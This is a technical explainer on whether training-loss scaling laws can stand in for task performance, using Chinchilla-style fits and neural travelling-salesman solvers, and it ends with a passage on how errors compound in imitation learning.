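# Can training-loss scaling laws stand in for task performance as models and problems grow?

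## What training loss measures and what a scaling law predicts

In pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model, the model learns to predict each next piece of text from the pieces before it, using a vast body of text. The training loss measures how bad those predictions are. As developers enlarge the model, add text or use more computation, the loss falls along a curve so regular that they can forecast the loss of a large training run from a handful of small ones. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law.

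People who use a model want a correct proof, a working program or a short delivery route, not a low loss. Scores on such tasks take more work to measure and can jump abruptly, so extrapolating the loss is an appealing way to forecast task performance. This sometimes works, but it can fail. Neural solvers for the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities, can get better at predicting the next step while their tours get worse. Whether the loss can stand in for task performance depends on what exactly the loss averages over and on what someone held fixed when fitting the curve.

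### Cross-entropy, perplexity and bits per byte

A model assigns a probability to each item that could come next. Its loss on one prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct item, measured in nats. If a model gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its loss is 0.36 nats when the first is correct, 1.61 when the second is and 2.30 when the third is. Suppose this situation comes up ten times, and the first option is correct six times, the second three times and the third once. The losses add up to 9.27, an average of 0.927 per prediction. This average is the cross-entropy loss, also known as the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

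A model that gave the true frequencies, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, would have an average loss of 0.898. This is the irreducible loss, which no model can beat in the long run because the remaining uncertainty is in the data. Reducing the loss from 0.927 to 0.898 is a real improvement in prediction, but both models rank the same option first, so both would be right six times in ten.

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. Here it is e^0.927, or about 2.5, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely options. Guessing at random among three options gives a perplexity of 3.

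In a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into them, and the loss per token depends on how it does so. Suppose one tokenizer splits a text into 250 tokens, and a model trained with it has an average loss of 2.8 nats per token. Another tokenizer splits the same text into 200 tokens, and its model averages 3.4 nats per token. The first model has the lower loss per token but the higher total loss, 700 nats against 680.

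Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula, which multiplies tokens per byte by the loss per token and divides by ln 2 to convert nats to bits. The two models above have 1.01 and 0.98 bits per byte. Byte-level perplexity makes the same correction, and *zip2zip* (2025) computes it by raising per-token perplexity to the power of one over the number of bytes per token.

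Such measures are not fully independent of the tokenizer, although both *zip2zip* and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describe them that way. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, computed bits per byte for untrained models that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A neutral measure would score all these models equally. Their scores differed because a larger vocabulary raises the loss per token and lowers the number of tokens per byte, and the two effects do not cancel. The vocabulary size with the best score was about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. Two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training, far more than the 0.03 in the example above. This problem does not arise among models that share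 a tokenizer, because the conversion factor is then constant for a given text.

### Training loss and held-out loss

A model's loss on its training text and its loss on text it has never seen are different quantities. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) show how much the two can differ when polynomials are fitted to noisy samples of a smooth curve. As the polynomial gains coefficients, its error on the samples falls steadily and reaches zero once there are as many coefficients as samples. Its error on new points falls at first, rises to a peak at that same number of coefficients, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

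In standard language-model pretraining, the model passes over its data once. Each batch of text is new when the model meets it, so the training loss is usually close to a held-out loss, which is why people use the terms loosely. Most scaling laws describe held-out loss in any case. The distinction matters more when good text runs short and developers repeat it. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) adds an overfitting term to its scaling law. This term is zero for a single pass and grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the unique text.

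### The power law and its floor

The form most people now start from is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* calls it the Chinchilla loss surface, after the model for which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted it in 2022. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model being finite, and the third is the extra loss from the data being finite. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. Training compute C, counted in arithmetic operations, is roughly 6ND.

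Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the Chinchilla data and obtained E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. These values predict a loss of 2.53 for a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. Multiplying both by ten, which takes a hundred times the compute, lowers the predicted loss to 2.13, and doing so again lowers it to 1.95. Each step cuts the excess over the floor, L − E, by 56%, from 0.71 to 0.31 to 0.14. The raw loss falls by 16% and then by only 8%, which looks as if progress is slowing, because the raw loss includes the constant floor E.

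The floor, E, must therefore be subtracted from the loss to get a straight line on log-log axes. If L − E = A/N^α, then log(L − E) = log A − α log N, a line with slope −α. The slope of log L itself is −α(L − E)/L, which flattens as the loss approaches E. Popular accounts often skip the subtraction and describe the loss itself as a straight line on log-log axes. In Barkeshli and colleagues' fits to six models from the Pythia series, leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the squared error almost ten times larger.

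E equals the entropy of the data only if the fitted model family could, with unlimited scale, learn everything there is to learn. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same formula to two-layer networks with a context of just 100 tokens, the floor was 2.80. Some of the difference from 1.82 comes from different text and tokenization, but such a short context also raises the floor. Useful gains may remain even when the loss is close to the floor. A comment under *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* points to earlier evidence that generative models retrained as classifiers kept improving as their loss neared E.

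The power law holds only over a limited range. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes a plateau at small data, where the model can do little more than make a best guess, followed by the power law and then the floor. A fitted exponent applies only to the power-law range and to the family of models used to fit it.

### How the fits go wrong

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats scaling laws as a framework relating compute, loss, model size (N) and data (D), centred on how to divide compute between N and D. This definition does not include task performance. Even for their intended purpose, fitted scaling laws have a mixed record.

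OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws implied that most extra compute should go into a larger model, with the best parameter count N growing with compute C as C^0.73. The Chinchilla work split the increase about evenly between parameters and tokens. Barkeshli and colleagues recovered both results from the same small networks by changing whether they counted the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors). Excluding them gave an exponent of 0.74 and including them gave a nearly even split, so the counting convention accounted for much of the disagreement. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed the field in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that studies differ in their equation, training set-up and optimization method, and that each may affect the conclusions.

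The original Chinchilla fit was flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the published plots and concluded that the original optimizer had stopped before it converged. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, but the Chinchilla team had probably run fewer than 500. In Epoch AI's summary of the same work, also titled *Chinchilla Scaling*, the corrected law has a higher loss floor and a higher data exponent than the original.

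Even with better optimization, the floor, E, is hard to estimate from runs whose loss stays well above it, and as *Skaling* (2026) points out, the other coefficients shift to compensate for any error in E. *Skaling* instead fits differences in loss between pairs of runs, which cancels E, and estimates E afterwards. To test how tightly the data constrain the fit, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the five-parameter law to four published sets of training runs in the standard way, then searched for other parameter values that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest training compute, the estimated compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits. Imperfect optimization explains part of that spread, but on a synthetic data set, the estimates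 from two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

I would not conclude from this that loss forecasts are worthless.

The fitted runs constrain a short extrapolation far better than one over a factor of 300. A scaling law can be tested directly by fitting it to the smaller runs and checking whether it predicts larger runs left out of the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends doing this and inspecting the residuals as well as the exponent.

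### When loss can stand in for solution quality

Suppose the task has a measure of its own. For a route this could be the suboptimality s, the gap between the cost of the model's solution and the cost of the best one. In the simplest case both the excess loss and the suboptimality follow power laws in compute:

L − E = k·C^(−a)

s = m·C^(−b)

Solving the first equation for compute gives C = ((L − E)/k)^(−1/a). Putting that into the second gives

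s = m·((L − E)/k)^(b/a)

so s is proportional to (L − E)^(b/a). Compute has dropped out, and the loss alone fixes the quality of the solution.

This worked example uses a = 0.16, the value Barkeshli and colleagues found for the Chinchilla data when each compute budget is divided optimally, and an invented b = 0.24, so b/a is 1.5. It assumes a loss floor of 1.80 and a first model with a loss of 2.20 and routes 10% longer than the best. Using 100 times the compute multiplies the excess loss by 0.48, from 0.40 to 0.19. The suboptimality should then be 10% × 0.48^1.5, or 3.3%, and the second law gives the same figure directly. After another hundredfold increase in compute, the loss is 1.89 and the routes are 1.1% too long.

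An error in the floor, E, makes the predictions here wrong in a way that is easy to miss. Someone who believes that E is 1.70 can still match the first two models exactly by using an exponent of 2.05 instead of 1.5. The error appears only at the third model, where the formula predicts a suboptimality of 1.4% from a loss of 1.89.

The derivation holds only for the way of dividing compute between parameters and data, the kind of data and the problem size used to fit both laws. Outside those conditions, quite different models can have the same loss. By the refitted Chinchilla law, a model with half a billion parameters trained on 48 billion tokens has the same loss, 2.53, as one with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. The derivation does not show that these two models would find equally good routes. The suboptimality may also have a floor above zero, which would need to be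 subtracted as well.

### Three kinds of change

The derivation covers the case of a larger model on the same problem. The text, tokenizer and task stay fixed while N, D and C grow, so a stable relation between loss and score has a fair chance of holding. For example, Schaeffer and Koyejo cite evidence that, as pretraining scales, the probability models give to reference solutions tracks pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

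The scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β has no term for problem size, so it doesn't predict how the loss changes when the same model is given a larger problem. A route through 500 cities has a different mix of easy and hard choices than a route through 50, so both the average loss per step and its floor, E, can change. The loss per step may fall simply because a greater share of the steps are easy, even though the model has more steps to get right.

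Changing the training recipe can change the scaling law. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the exponent for model size rose from about 0.35 to about 0.5 in small networks when they used a different scheme for scaling initial weights and learning rates, though the two sets of runs also differed in context length and batch size. Vegesna and colleagues used a recipe that repeats data and combines several models. Under the resulting law, the recommended parameter count for five trillion tokens and 10^29 operations is about 7,000 times Chinchilla's. That figure is a long extrapolation, but it shows that little of a fitted law may carry over to a new recipe.

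The link between loss and task performance can also weaken. Schaeffer and Koyejo studied models with the same 24-layer design, trained on the same documents in the same order but with 85 different tokenizers. They compared each model's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks with its score on those benchmarks. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on grade-school mathematics, and the correlation on a grammar test was +0.02. The scores are noisy, which would weaken any correlation, but the grammar test was the least noisy of the four. For multiple-choice questions, they traced the cause by splitting the loss on a correct answer into two parts, one for producing any of the listed options and one for picking the right option. Changing the tokenizer mostly affected the first part, while accuracy depends only on how the options compare with one another.

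## Loss and solution quality on the travelling salesman problem

A tour in the travelling salesman problem is a closed route that visits each city once. Neither the starting point nor the direction changes a tour's length, so n cities have (n − 1)!/2 different tours. That makes 12 tours for five cities and about 3 × 10^62 for 50.

Weissman, Krumdick and Abbott (2025), in *Complexity Scaling Laws for Neural Models using Combinatorial Optimization*, used this problem to measure how a neural network's solutions change with the size of the problem as well as the size of the model, as earlier work had done with board size in the game of Hex. They placed cities at random in a square with sides of length 1. At the sizes they studied, a program called Concorde can find the shortest tour exactly, so they could measure suboptimality directly:

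s = average length of the model's tours − average length of the optimal tours

On one 40-city problem, for example, a model's tour was 0.08 longer than the best one, in units of the square's side.

A perfect solver would have s = 0, so the floor of s is known, whereas the floor of a loss curve has to be estimated. Subtracting the optimum matters most when the number of cities n changes, because the length of the shortest tour grows roughly as the square root of n.

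### How the models build and learn tours

The network builds a tour one city at a time. An encoder turns the coordinates of all the cities into vectors, and a decoder combines these with the cities chosen so far to give each unvisited city a probability. This design is called a pointer network. The options at each step are cities in the input, so their number changes with the problem, whereas a language model selects from a fixed vocabulary. To score a model, Weissman and colleagues sampled one tour per problem, drawing each next city at random according to these probabilities. They did no search afterwards, so s reflects only the model's output.

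They trained separate models in two ways. For supervised training, they used Concorde to solve 12.8 million problems of each size, 128 million in all. At each step the model received the optimal tour so far and learned to give a higher probability to the next city in it. The loss is the cross-entropy per city, the same quantity as a language model's loss per token. Each model made a single pass through the data. The model continued from a correct partial tour in training and when they measured its loss, but when they measured the tours it produced, it had to continue from its own earlier choices, including any mistakes.

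The other method was reinforcement learning, which needs no optimal tours. The model generates a tour and receives its length as a penalty. A second part of the network, the critic, predicts that length. Training makes the choices that produced the tour more likely if it is shorter than predicted and less likely if it is longer. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far one update can change the probabilities. These models trained for one million updates on newly generated problems.

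### A larger model on the same problem

In the first set of experiments, every problem had 20 cities, and the researchers varied the width of the network to get 12 models with between about 60,000 and 6 million parameters. Suboptimality fell as a power law in the parameter count N:

s = (442/N)^0.582 for reinforcement learning

s = (1,380/N)^0.712 for supervised training

Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the suboptimality by 74% under reinforcement learning and 81% under supervised training. The two curves cross at around 230,000 parameters, above which the supervised models produce shorter tours. The best suboptimality for a given amount of training compute also followed a power law, with exponents of 0.439 for reinforcement learning and 0.555 for supervised training, so ten times the compute cut it by 64% and 72%. Supervised training made better use of compute, but it first needed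 optimal solutions, and Concorde took about ten days to solve 1.28 million 50-city problems.

The supervised loss also fell as a power law in both parameters and compute, so here it could stand in for solution quality. A developer comparing supervised models on 20-city problems could have used the next-city loss to predict which model would find shorter tours.

Reinforcement learning has no equivalent loss. The actor loss, the part of the PPO loss that trains the tour-building choices, depends on how each tour compares with the critic's prediction. If one model's tours have an average length of 4.2 and its critic predicts 4.2, while a better model's tours average 3.9 and its critic predicts 3.9, both models have an average actor loss near zero. Weissman and colleagues found that the mean actor loss hovered around zero at every model size and showed no trend.

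Its standard deviation, however, shrank as a power law, as did the critic's loss, the squared error of its length predictions. One likely reason is that a better model produces less variable tours for a given problem, so the critic makes smaller errors. The critic's loss was also less sensitive to chance. One model with about 168,000 parameters did unusually well, probably because of its random starting weights, and including it noticeably skewed the compute law for suboptimality but hardly changed the one for critic loss. Still, the researchers had little need for either measure, because tour length, which reinforcement learning optimizes, already gave a smooth curve.

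### More cities for a model of the same size

For the second set of experiments, they fixed the size of the network and trained a new model for each number of cities, from 5 to 50 in steps of five. Each model faced problems of the size it had trained on. Suboptimality now rose:

s = ((n − 4.99)/191)^1.86 for reinforcement learning

s = ((n − 4.99)/224)^1.69 for supervised training

The offset of 4.99 makes s almost zero at five cities, where the models were close to perfect. It also makes s grow faster than the exponent alone would. Going from 20 to 40 cities multiplies n − 4.99 by 2.33 rather than 2, so under reinforcement learning the suboptimality grows by a factor of 4.8.

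Some growth in s would be unsurprising, since longer tours leave room for larger errors. Dividing s by the optimal tour length shows whether the models' relative error also grew. Weissman and colleagues fitted the optimal length as ((n + 0.215)/0.906)^0.433. The table gives the results for reinforcement learning.

| Cities | Optimal tour length | Suboptimality | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.85 | 0.0011 | 0.04% |
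| 20 | 3.84 | 0.009 | 0.23% |
| 30 | 4.57 | 0.023 | 0.50% |
| 40 | 5.17 | 0.043 | 0.82% |

The relative gap grows 3.6-fold between 20 and 40 cities, and the excess length per city more than doubles, from 0.00044 to 0.00107. The average step must therefore add more excess length in the larger problem, so having more steps at which to go wrong cannot by itself explain the growth.

The supervised models' next-city loss fell exponentially as the number of cities grew, even though their tours got worse. By the supervised law, going from 10 to 30 cities multiplies the suboptimality by 15, from 0.0016 to 0.025, and raises the relative gap from 0.06% to 0.54%. Ranking the problem sizes by average loss per city would therefore give the wrong order for tour quality.

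In the supervised models, the critic learned to predict the length of the optimal tour. Its error grew with the number of cities along the same kind of curve as the suboptimality, so the critic's loss correctly indicated that tours got worse with more cities, while the other loss measured on the same network indicated the opposite.

### Why the next-city loss might fall

Weissman and colleagues suggest that larger problems give the model more information per label, because each label identifies one city as the correct next choice and rules out the other n − 1. This count holds only for the first step, because the model cannot choose a city it has already visited. Over a whole tour, a label rules out an average of (n − 1)/2 cities, which is 2 for five cities and 14.5 for 30. The average still grows with the problem, as the explanation requires.

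If a model guessed uniformly among the unvisited cities, its average loss would be ln(n!)/n, which rises from 0.96 nats with five cities to 2.49 with 30. The trained models' loss fell as cities were added, so they were learning something that more than offset the extra options.

The experiment cannot show whether the ruled-out cities were responsible, because the number of labels also grew. Each model was trained on 12.8 million tours, which provided 384 million next-city choices for 30-city problems and 64 million for five-city problems. A direct test would keep the total number of choices fixed, or train the model to distinguish the correct city from a fixed number of alternatives.

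Part of the fall could also come from an ambiguity in the labels. A closed tour has the same length in either direction, but a label shows only one. Unless the labels follow a convention that the model can learn, it can predict the direction no better than chance, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the total loss for each tour. Averaged over the steps, this is 0.14 nats with five cities but only 0.02 with 30. If the model also has to predict an arbitrary starting city, the combined contribution falls from 0.46 to 0.14 nats. This part of the loss would shrink as cities were added even if the model got no better at finding short routes.

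The ambiguity is unlikely to explain everything. Its contribution would fall more slowly than an exponential. The researchers tried a power-law decay, but it converged too slowly to match the data and implied a negative loss floor, which is impossible. They did not report the loss for the first few steps separately, which would show how much the ambiguity matters.

Neither explanation accounts for the worsening tours. The models trained by reinforcement learning had no labels, yet their suboptimality grew in much the same way, so the cause probably lies in the problem and the fixed size of the network. The joint loss over a whole tour might have risen with the suboptimality, since it sums over more steps, but Weissman and colleagues did not measure it. Even the joint loss would not depend on distance. For a given probability of the correct city, it would be the same whether the model's most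 likely choice lengthened the tour by 0.001 or by 0.5.

### More dimensions and a simpler solver

To make the problem harder without increasing the number of possible tours, Weissman and colleagues kept the number of cities at 10 or 20 and placed them in spaces of up to 100 dimensions. They used only reinforcement learning in this experiment. As the number of dimensions grew, suboptimality rose and then levelled off, approaching a fitted limit of 0.053 for 10 cities and 0.209 for 20. A limit makes sense because the difference between a random tour and the best one also approaches a constant in high dimensions.

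A power law that grew without limit fitted the 20-city results poorly. One that levelled off fitted better, but it flattened slightly too slowly. It also put the limits for suboptimality at 0.31 for 10 cities and 0.25 for 20, giving the easier problem the higher limit. The researchers chose the exponential, which they found the most predictive and which put the limits in a sensible order.

They then repeated the measurements with 2-opt, a classical method that starts from a random tour and reverses sections of it as long as this shortens the tour. As the number of dimensions grew, its suboptimality levelled off in a similar way, at 0.057 and 0.254. As the number of cities grew, its suboptimality rose almost in a straight line, unlike that of the neural models. But when they stopped 2-opt after a fixed number of moves, its suboptimality followed a power law, with an exponent ranging from 1.27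 for five moves to 2.09 for 25.

Weissman and colleagues offer this as an analogy. A network of fixed size may do only a fixed amount of improvement, and so end up further from a good tour as the number of possible tours grows. The matching curves don't show that the network does anything like 2-opt internally, and the shortened search's tours were much further from optimal than the network's.

### How far to trust the growth law

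Each point on these curves comes from a single training run. To test how much each run mattered, the researchers refitted the laws with one run left out at a time. The exponents for model size were fairly stable, between 0.545 and 0.593 for reinforcement learning and between 0.701 and 0.745 for supervised training. The exponents for the number of cities varied more, ranging from 1.81 to 2.22 for reinforcement learning and from 1.48 to 1.94 for supervised training when the offset was also refitted. These two ranges overlap, so the data are not enough to show which method scales better to larger problems, but both lie well above 1.

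The fits also leave out runs that had not converged, including the larger models in the 20-city series and the reinforcement-learning run on 50 cities, which took 24 days on one graphics processor and still ended far above the curve. The supervised fit appears to stop at 30 cities. The researchers measured loss at the same sizes, so the finding that loss falls appears to stop there too. Every omitted run had a higher suboptimality than the law predicted, which fits the researchers' view that these models needed more training. The laws therefore estimate what a model could reach with ample training, and suboptimality would grow faster than they predict on a fixed training budget.

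A smaller concern is that the supervised models may have been trained on their test problems. One training pass in batches of 175 covers all 12.8 million problems of a given size, and the evaluation used the first 1.28 million problems of the same data set. The models probably memorized little in a single pass through so much data, so any overlap should not change the trends much.

The growth law cannot hold for arbitrarily large problems. The suboptimality of a random tour grows almost in proportion to n, whereas under the law for reinforcement learning, suboptimality grows as n^1.86. The two curves meet at roughly 40,000 cities, and beyond that the law implies that a trained model would produce worse tours than random ones.

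The fitted curve probably fails much earlier. At 1,000 cities it gives a suboptimality of 21.5, while the optimal tour is about 23 long, so the model's tours would be over 90% longer than optimal. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that going to the nearest unvisited city gave tours 25% longer than optimal at that size. A trained network could do worse than this rule, but a curve fitted to at most 45 cities gives little reason to expect that.

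The nearest-city rule, which uses only nearby cities, also shows that the relative gap need not grow with problem size. In Ba and colleagues' tests, its gap was 24.7% at 100 cities, 25.0% at 1,000 and 23.9% at 10,000. The networks were almost perfect on tiny problems but lost that advantage as the problems grew.

Weissman and colleagues studied only one problem, and it is unusually easy to approximate. Distances in a plane obey the triangle inequality, and polynomial-time algorithms can provably get close to the shortest tour, which is not true of many other hard optimization problems. It is not known whether the same smooth growth would appear in other problems.

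An older experiment also found that the relative gap grows with the number of cities. Joshi, Laurent and Bresson (2019), in *On Learning Paradigms for the Travelling Salesman Problem*, trained networks with about 700,000 parameters on 20, 50 or 100 cities and tested each one at its training size. When the networks always chose the most probable next city, the gap rose from 0.4% to 2.1% to 4.9% with reinforcement learning, and from 0.4% to 4.6% to 10.6% with supervised training. Weissman and colleagues' reinforcement-learning law gives 0.2%, 1.2% and 3.5% for these sizes, the last two by extrapolation. The architectures and training differed, so this rough agreement is only weak evidence for the law.

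In Joshi and colleagues' results, tour quality also depends heavily on how one extracts a tour from the model. Beam search, which keeps many partial tours and extends the most probable ones, cut the supervised model's gap at 100 cities from 10.6% to 0.4%. It cut the reinforcement-learning model's gap only to 2.9%, so the supervised model went from clearly worse to clearly better. The supervised model's weights and loss were the same with and without beam search, so a relation between loss and tour length holds only for a particular method of producing the tour.

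### Testing on larger problems than those in training

All these experiments trained and tested each model on problems of the same size. Users often want a solver that learns from small problems, where optimal tours are easy to compute, and then works on large ones. Such solvers usually produce worse results, because the larger problems are harder and unlike anything in the training data.

Joshi and colleagues also tested models on problem sizes they had not trained on. On 100-city problems, their reinforcement-learning model had a gap of 4.9% when trained on 100 cities and 15.2% when trained on 20. The gaps for their supervised model were 10.6% and 32.3%. The supervised model trained on 100 cities also did poorly on 20-city problems, with a gap of 48.7%, although these problems are far easier. Much of the increase in the gap must therefore come from the change in size itself, whether the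 problems get larger or smaller.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?*, made the same comparison for two solvers that were strong at the time. POMO, which builds a tour city by city, had a gap of 0.13% on 100 randomly placed cities after training at that size and 0.67% after training on 50 cities. For DACT, which starts with a complete tour and learns to improve it, the gap rose from 0.66% to 27.5%. Both solvers came within 1% of the optimum at the size they were trained on, so those results did not predict how differently they would respond to a doubling of the problem.

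Newer solvers handle larger problems much better, at least on random maps. In *GELD*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one model on optimal tours of up to 100 cities and then on its own improved tours of up to 1,000. Its decoder considers at most the 100 nearest unvisited cities, so the number of options stops growing as maps get larger. When the model chose the most probable city at each step, its gap was 1.1% at 100 cities, 2.9% at 1,000 and 9.3% at 10,000. Search reduced these gaps to 0.06%, 0.6% and 2.4%.

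When the first set of figures is converted to distances, the suboptimality of GELD's tours rises from about 0.09 at 100 cities to 6.8 at 10,000. That is a factor of 78 for 100 times as many cities, slightly less than proportional growth. Weissman and colleagues' growth law, with exponents of 1.7 to 1.9, would give a factor in the thousands. GELD differs in design, training and range of sizes, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these helped. But it does show that the steep growth at small sizes is not a general law for neural solvers.

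More training data can also help. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) compares two copies of the same network, one trained on a million problems and the other on ten million, with each problem seen only once. The copy trained on ten million found shorter tours on problems with 100 cities and on larger ones with 200, 500 and 1,000.

Real maps are harder than random ones. Ba and colleagues tested published models, without retraining, on 228 benchmark problems with up to 100,000 points, including national maps and circuit layouts. The table shows the average relative gap for two simple rules and four neural solvers. Random insertion adds points in random order, placing each where it lengthens the tour least. BQ and L2R build a tour step by step. The versions of SIL and DRHG shown rebuild parts of a complete tour for up to 1,000 rounds.

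| Method | Under 1,000 cities | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest city | 25.3% | 26.7% | 25.0% | 228 |
| Random insertion | 10.6% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 228 |
| BQ | 5.0% | 19.0% | 52.0% | 164 |
| L2R | 5.9% | 9.2% | 8.5% | 228 |
| SIL, with rebuilding | 0.8% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 228 |
| DRHG | 0.1% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 228 |

BQ beats random insertion on the small problems and loses to it on the larger ones. On random maps of 1,000 cities, BQ had a gap of only 2.3%, so good results on one kind of map are a poor guide to results on another. Its overall average of 14.0% leaves out the 64 problems it failed to solve, 46 of them in the largest group, so BQ did worse than the comparison with random insertion's 14.1% suggests. L2R's gap barely changes between the two larger groups, so a step-by-step solver can avoid BQ's sharp decline on larger problems.

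Another approach is to continue training at the larger size without optimal tours. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called ResizeCO. It first learns from optimal tours of small problems by minimizing a cross-entropy loss. On larger problems, where optimal tours take too much computation to find, it switches to reinforcement learning and trains directly on a measure of solution quality, with the length of the tour after a round of 2-opt as the penalty.

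When scaled from 100 to 500 cities, the complete system had a gap of 0.33%, compared with 2.7% without the reinforcement learning at the larger size and 2.3% without the initial training on small problems. From 500 to 1,000 cities, the gap was 0.21% for the complete system, 0.77% without the reinforcement learning and 2.75% without the initial training. Both stages helped, but at 1,000 cities the initial training on optimal tours reduced the gap more than the reinforcement learning did, even though it minimized loss on smaller problems.

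The gap still depends on the size of the jump. GenSCO, a supervised solver in the same comparison, had a gap of 0.25% going from 500 to 1,000 cities and 25% going from 1,000 to 10,000, about the same as the nearest-city rule. On the larger jump, ResizeCO had a gap of 2.05% and took 34 seconds for the whole test set. LKH-3, a classical solver with no learning, took 5.6 minutes and came within 0.09% of the reference tours.

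## How small errors per step add up over longer problems

On larger maps, a travelling salesman solver can predict each next city more accurately and still produce worse tours. One possible reason is that a larger map requires more choices, and the average loss per choice does not reflect how many there are.

### From loss per step to joint loss

When a model builds a solution in n steps, the probability of the whole solution is the product of the probabilities it gives to the individual steps, each conditional on the steps before it. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum. The joint loss of the solution is therefore n times the average loss per step, l, and the model reproduces the reference solution with a typical probability of

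P = exp(−nl)

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.020 nats per step on 20-step problems, and a second model, trained on 50-step problems, has a loss of 0.012 nats per step. The second model's loss per step is 40% lower, but its joint loss is 0.60 nats rather than 0.40, and P falls from 67% to 55%.

To keep the joint loss constant as the number of steps n grows, the loss per step l must fall in proportion to 1/n. Here it would have to reach 0.008. If l falls as n^(−c), the joint loss is proportional to n^(1−c), so it rises with n whenever c is less than 1.

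Weissman and colleagues fitted an exponential decay to their next-city loss. If the loss per step is l = a·exp(−n/τ), it falls more slowly than 1/n until n reaches τ and faster after that, so the joint loss nl rises until n = τ and then falls. If the loss per step also has a floor E above zero, the joint loss eventually grows as nE, however fast the rest of the loss shrinks.

### Where the arithmetic fails

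The formula gives the probability of reproducing one particular solution, but many tasks have several good ones. Suppose a problem has eight equally good solutions and a perfect model chooses each of them equally often. Its joint loss is ln 8, or 2.08, so P is 12.5%, although every answer it gives is right. A tour 0.1% longer than the reference also counts as a failure, just as a random tour does. One reason *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives for training routing models on tour length is that people want a competitive solution more than a copy of another algorithm's output.

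Errors also differ in how much they worsen the result. Two models can each miss the reference 45% of the time, one by swapping two neighbouring cities and the other by crossing the whole map. Some errors can be undone. A model that corrects a wrong line in a calculation can still reach the right answer, even though the joint loss counts that solution as a failure.

Averaging the loss over problems hides variation between them. Suppose the joint loss is 0.05 on nine problems out of ten and 5.55 on the tenth. The average is 0.60, which gives P = 55%. But the model reproduces the easy solutions 95% of the time and the hard one almost never, for an overall rate of 86%. The two figures differ because exp(−nl) is the geometric mean of the probabilities, which can never exceed the ordinary mean.

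The formula also assumes that the model samples each step from its own probabilities. If the model instead always takes the most probable step, and that step is always correct, it reproduces the reference every time.

Most of these omissions make exp(−nl) underestimate the chance of success. Their effects may not cancel out when we compare problem sizes, because a larger map can have many more nearly optimal tours.

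### Training on correct histories

The losses in this calculation come from teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct history at every step, even if it would have chosen differently. This makes training efficient because recorded solutions supply all the histories in advance. It also causes no error in the joint loss, since a model must get every earlier step right to reproduce the reference, and so only the correct histories matter.

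Teacher forcing leaves out what happens after the first mistake, when the model has to continue from a state that may be unlike anything in its training data. For example, recordings of careful drivers rarely show a car partly off the road. A model trained on them learns little about how to steer back, so a second error is more likely than the first was.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in imitation learning, where a system learns from an expert's demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. Next-token prediction is the same procedure with the text's writer as the expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound because the learner's actions affect the states it later faces. Their bound on regret, the expected reward lost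 relative to the expert, grows with the square of the number of steps.

To see where the square comes from, suppose each of H steps is worth up to one point, and the learner errs with probability ε at each step when it is in a state the expert would visit. A first mistake at step h could cost every point from there to the end, which is H − h + 1 points. Adding this up over all the steps gives an expected loss of at most

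ε(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

With an error rate ε of 0.1%, this comes to 5 points lost over 100 steps and 20 over 200. A learner that returned to the expert's path right after each mistake would lose only about 0.1 and 0.2 points. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound, up to a constant, as the smaller of H and εH², since a learner can't lose more than H points over H steps.

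The bound describes the worst case, which can occur even in a system with only three states. One remedy is to let the learner act, ask the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached, and train on those answers too. DAgger, the method in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), is based on this idea. When mistakes are recoverable, it can reduce the growth in regret from quadratic to roughly linear. However, it needs an expert to be available throughout training, which many applications lack.

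### A bound on the whole trajectory

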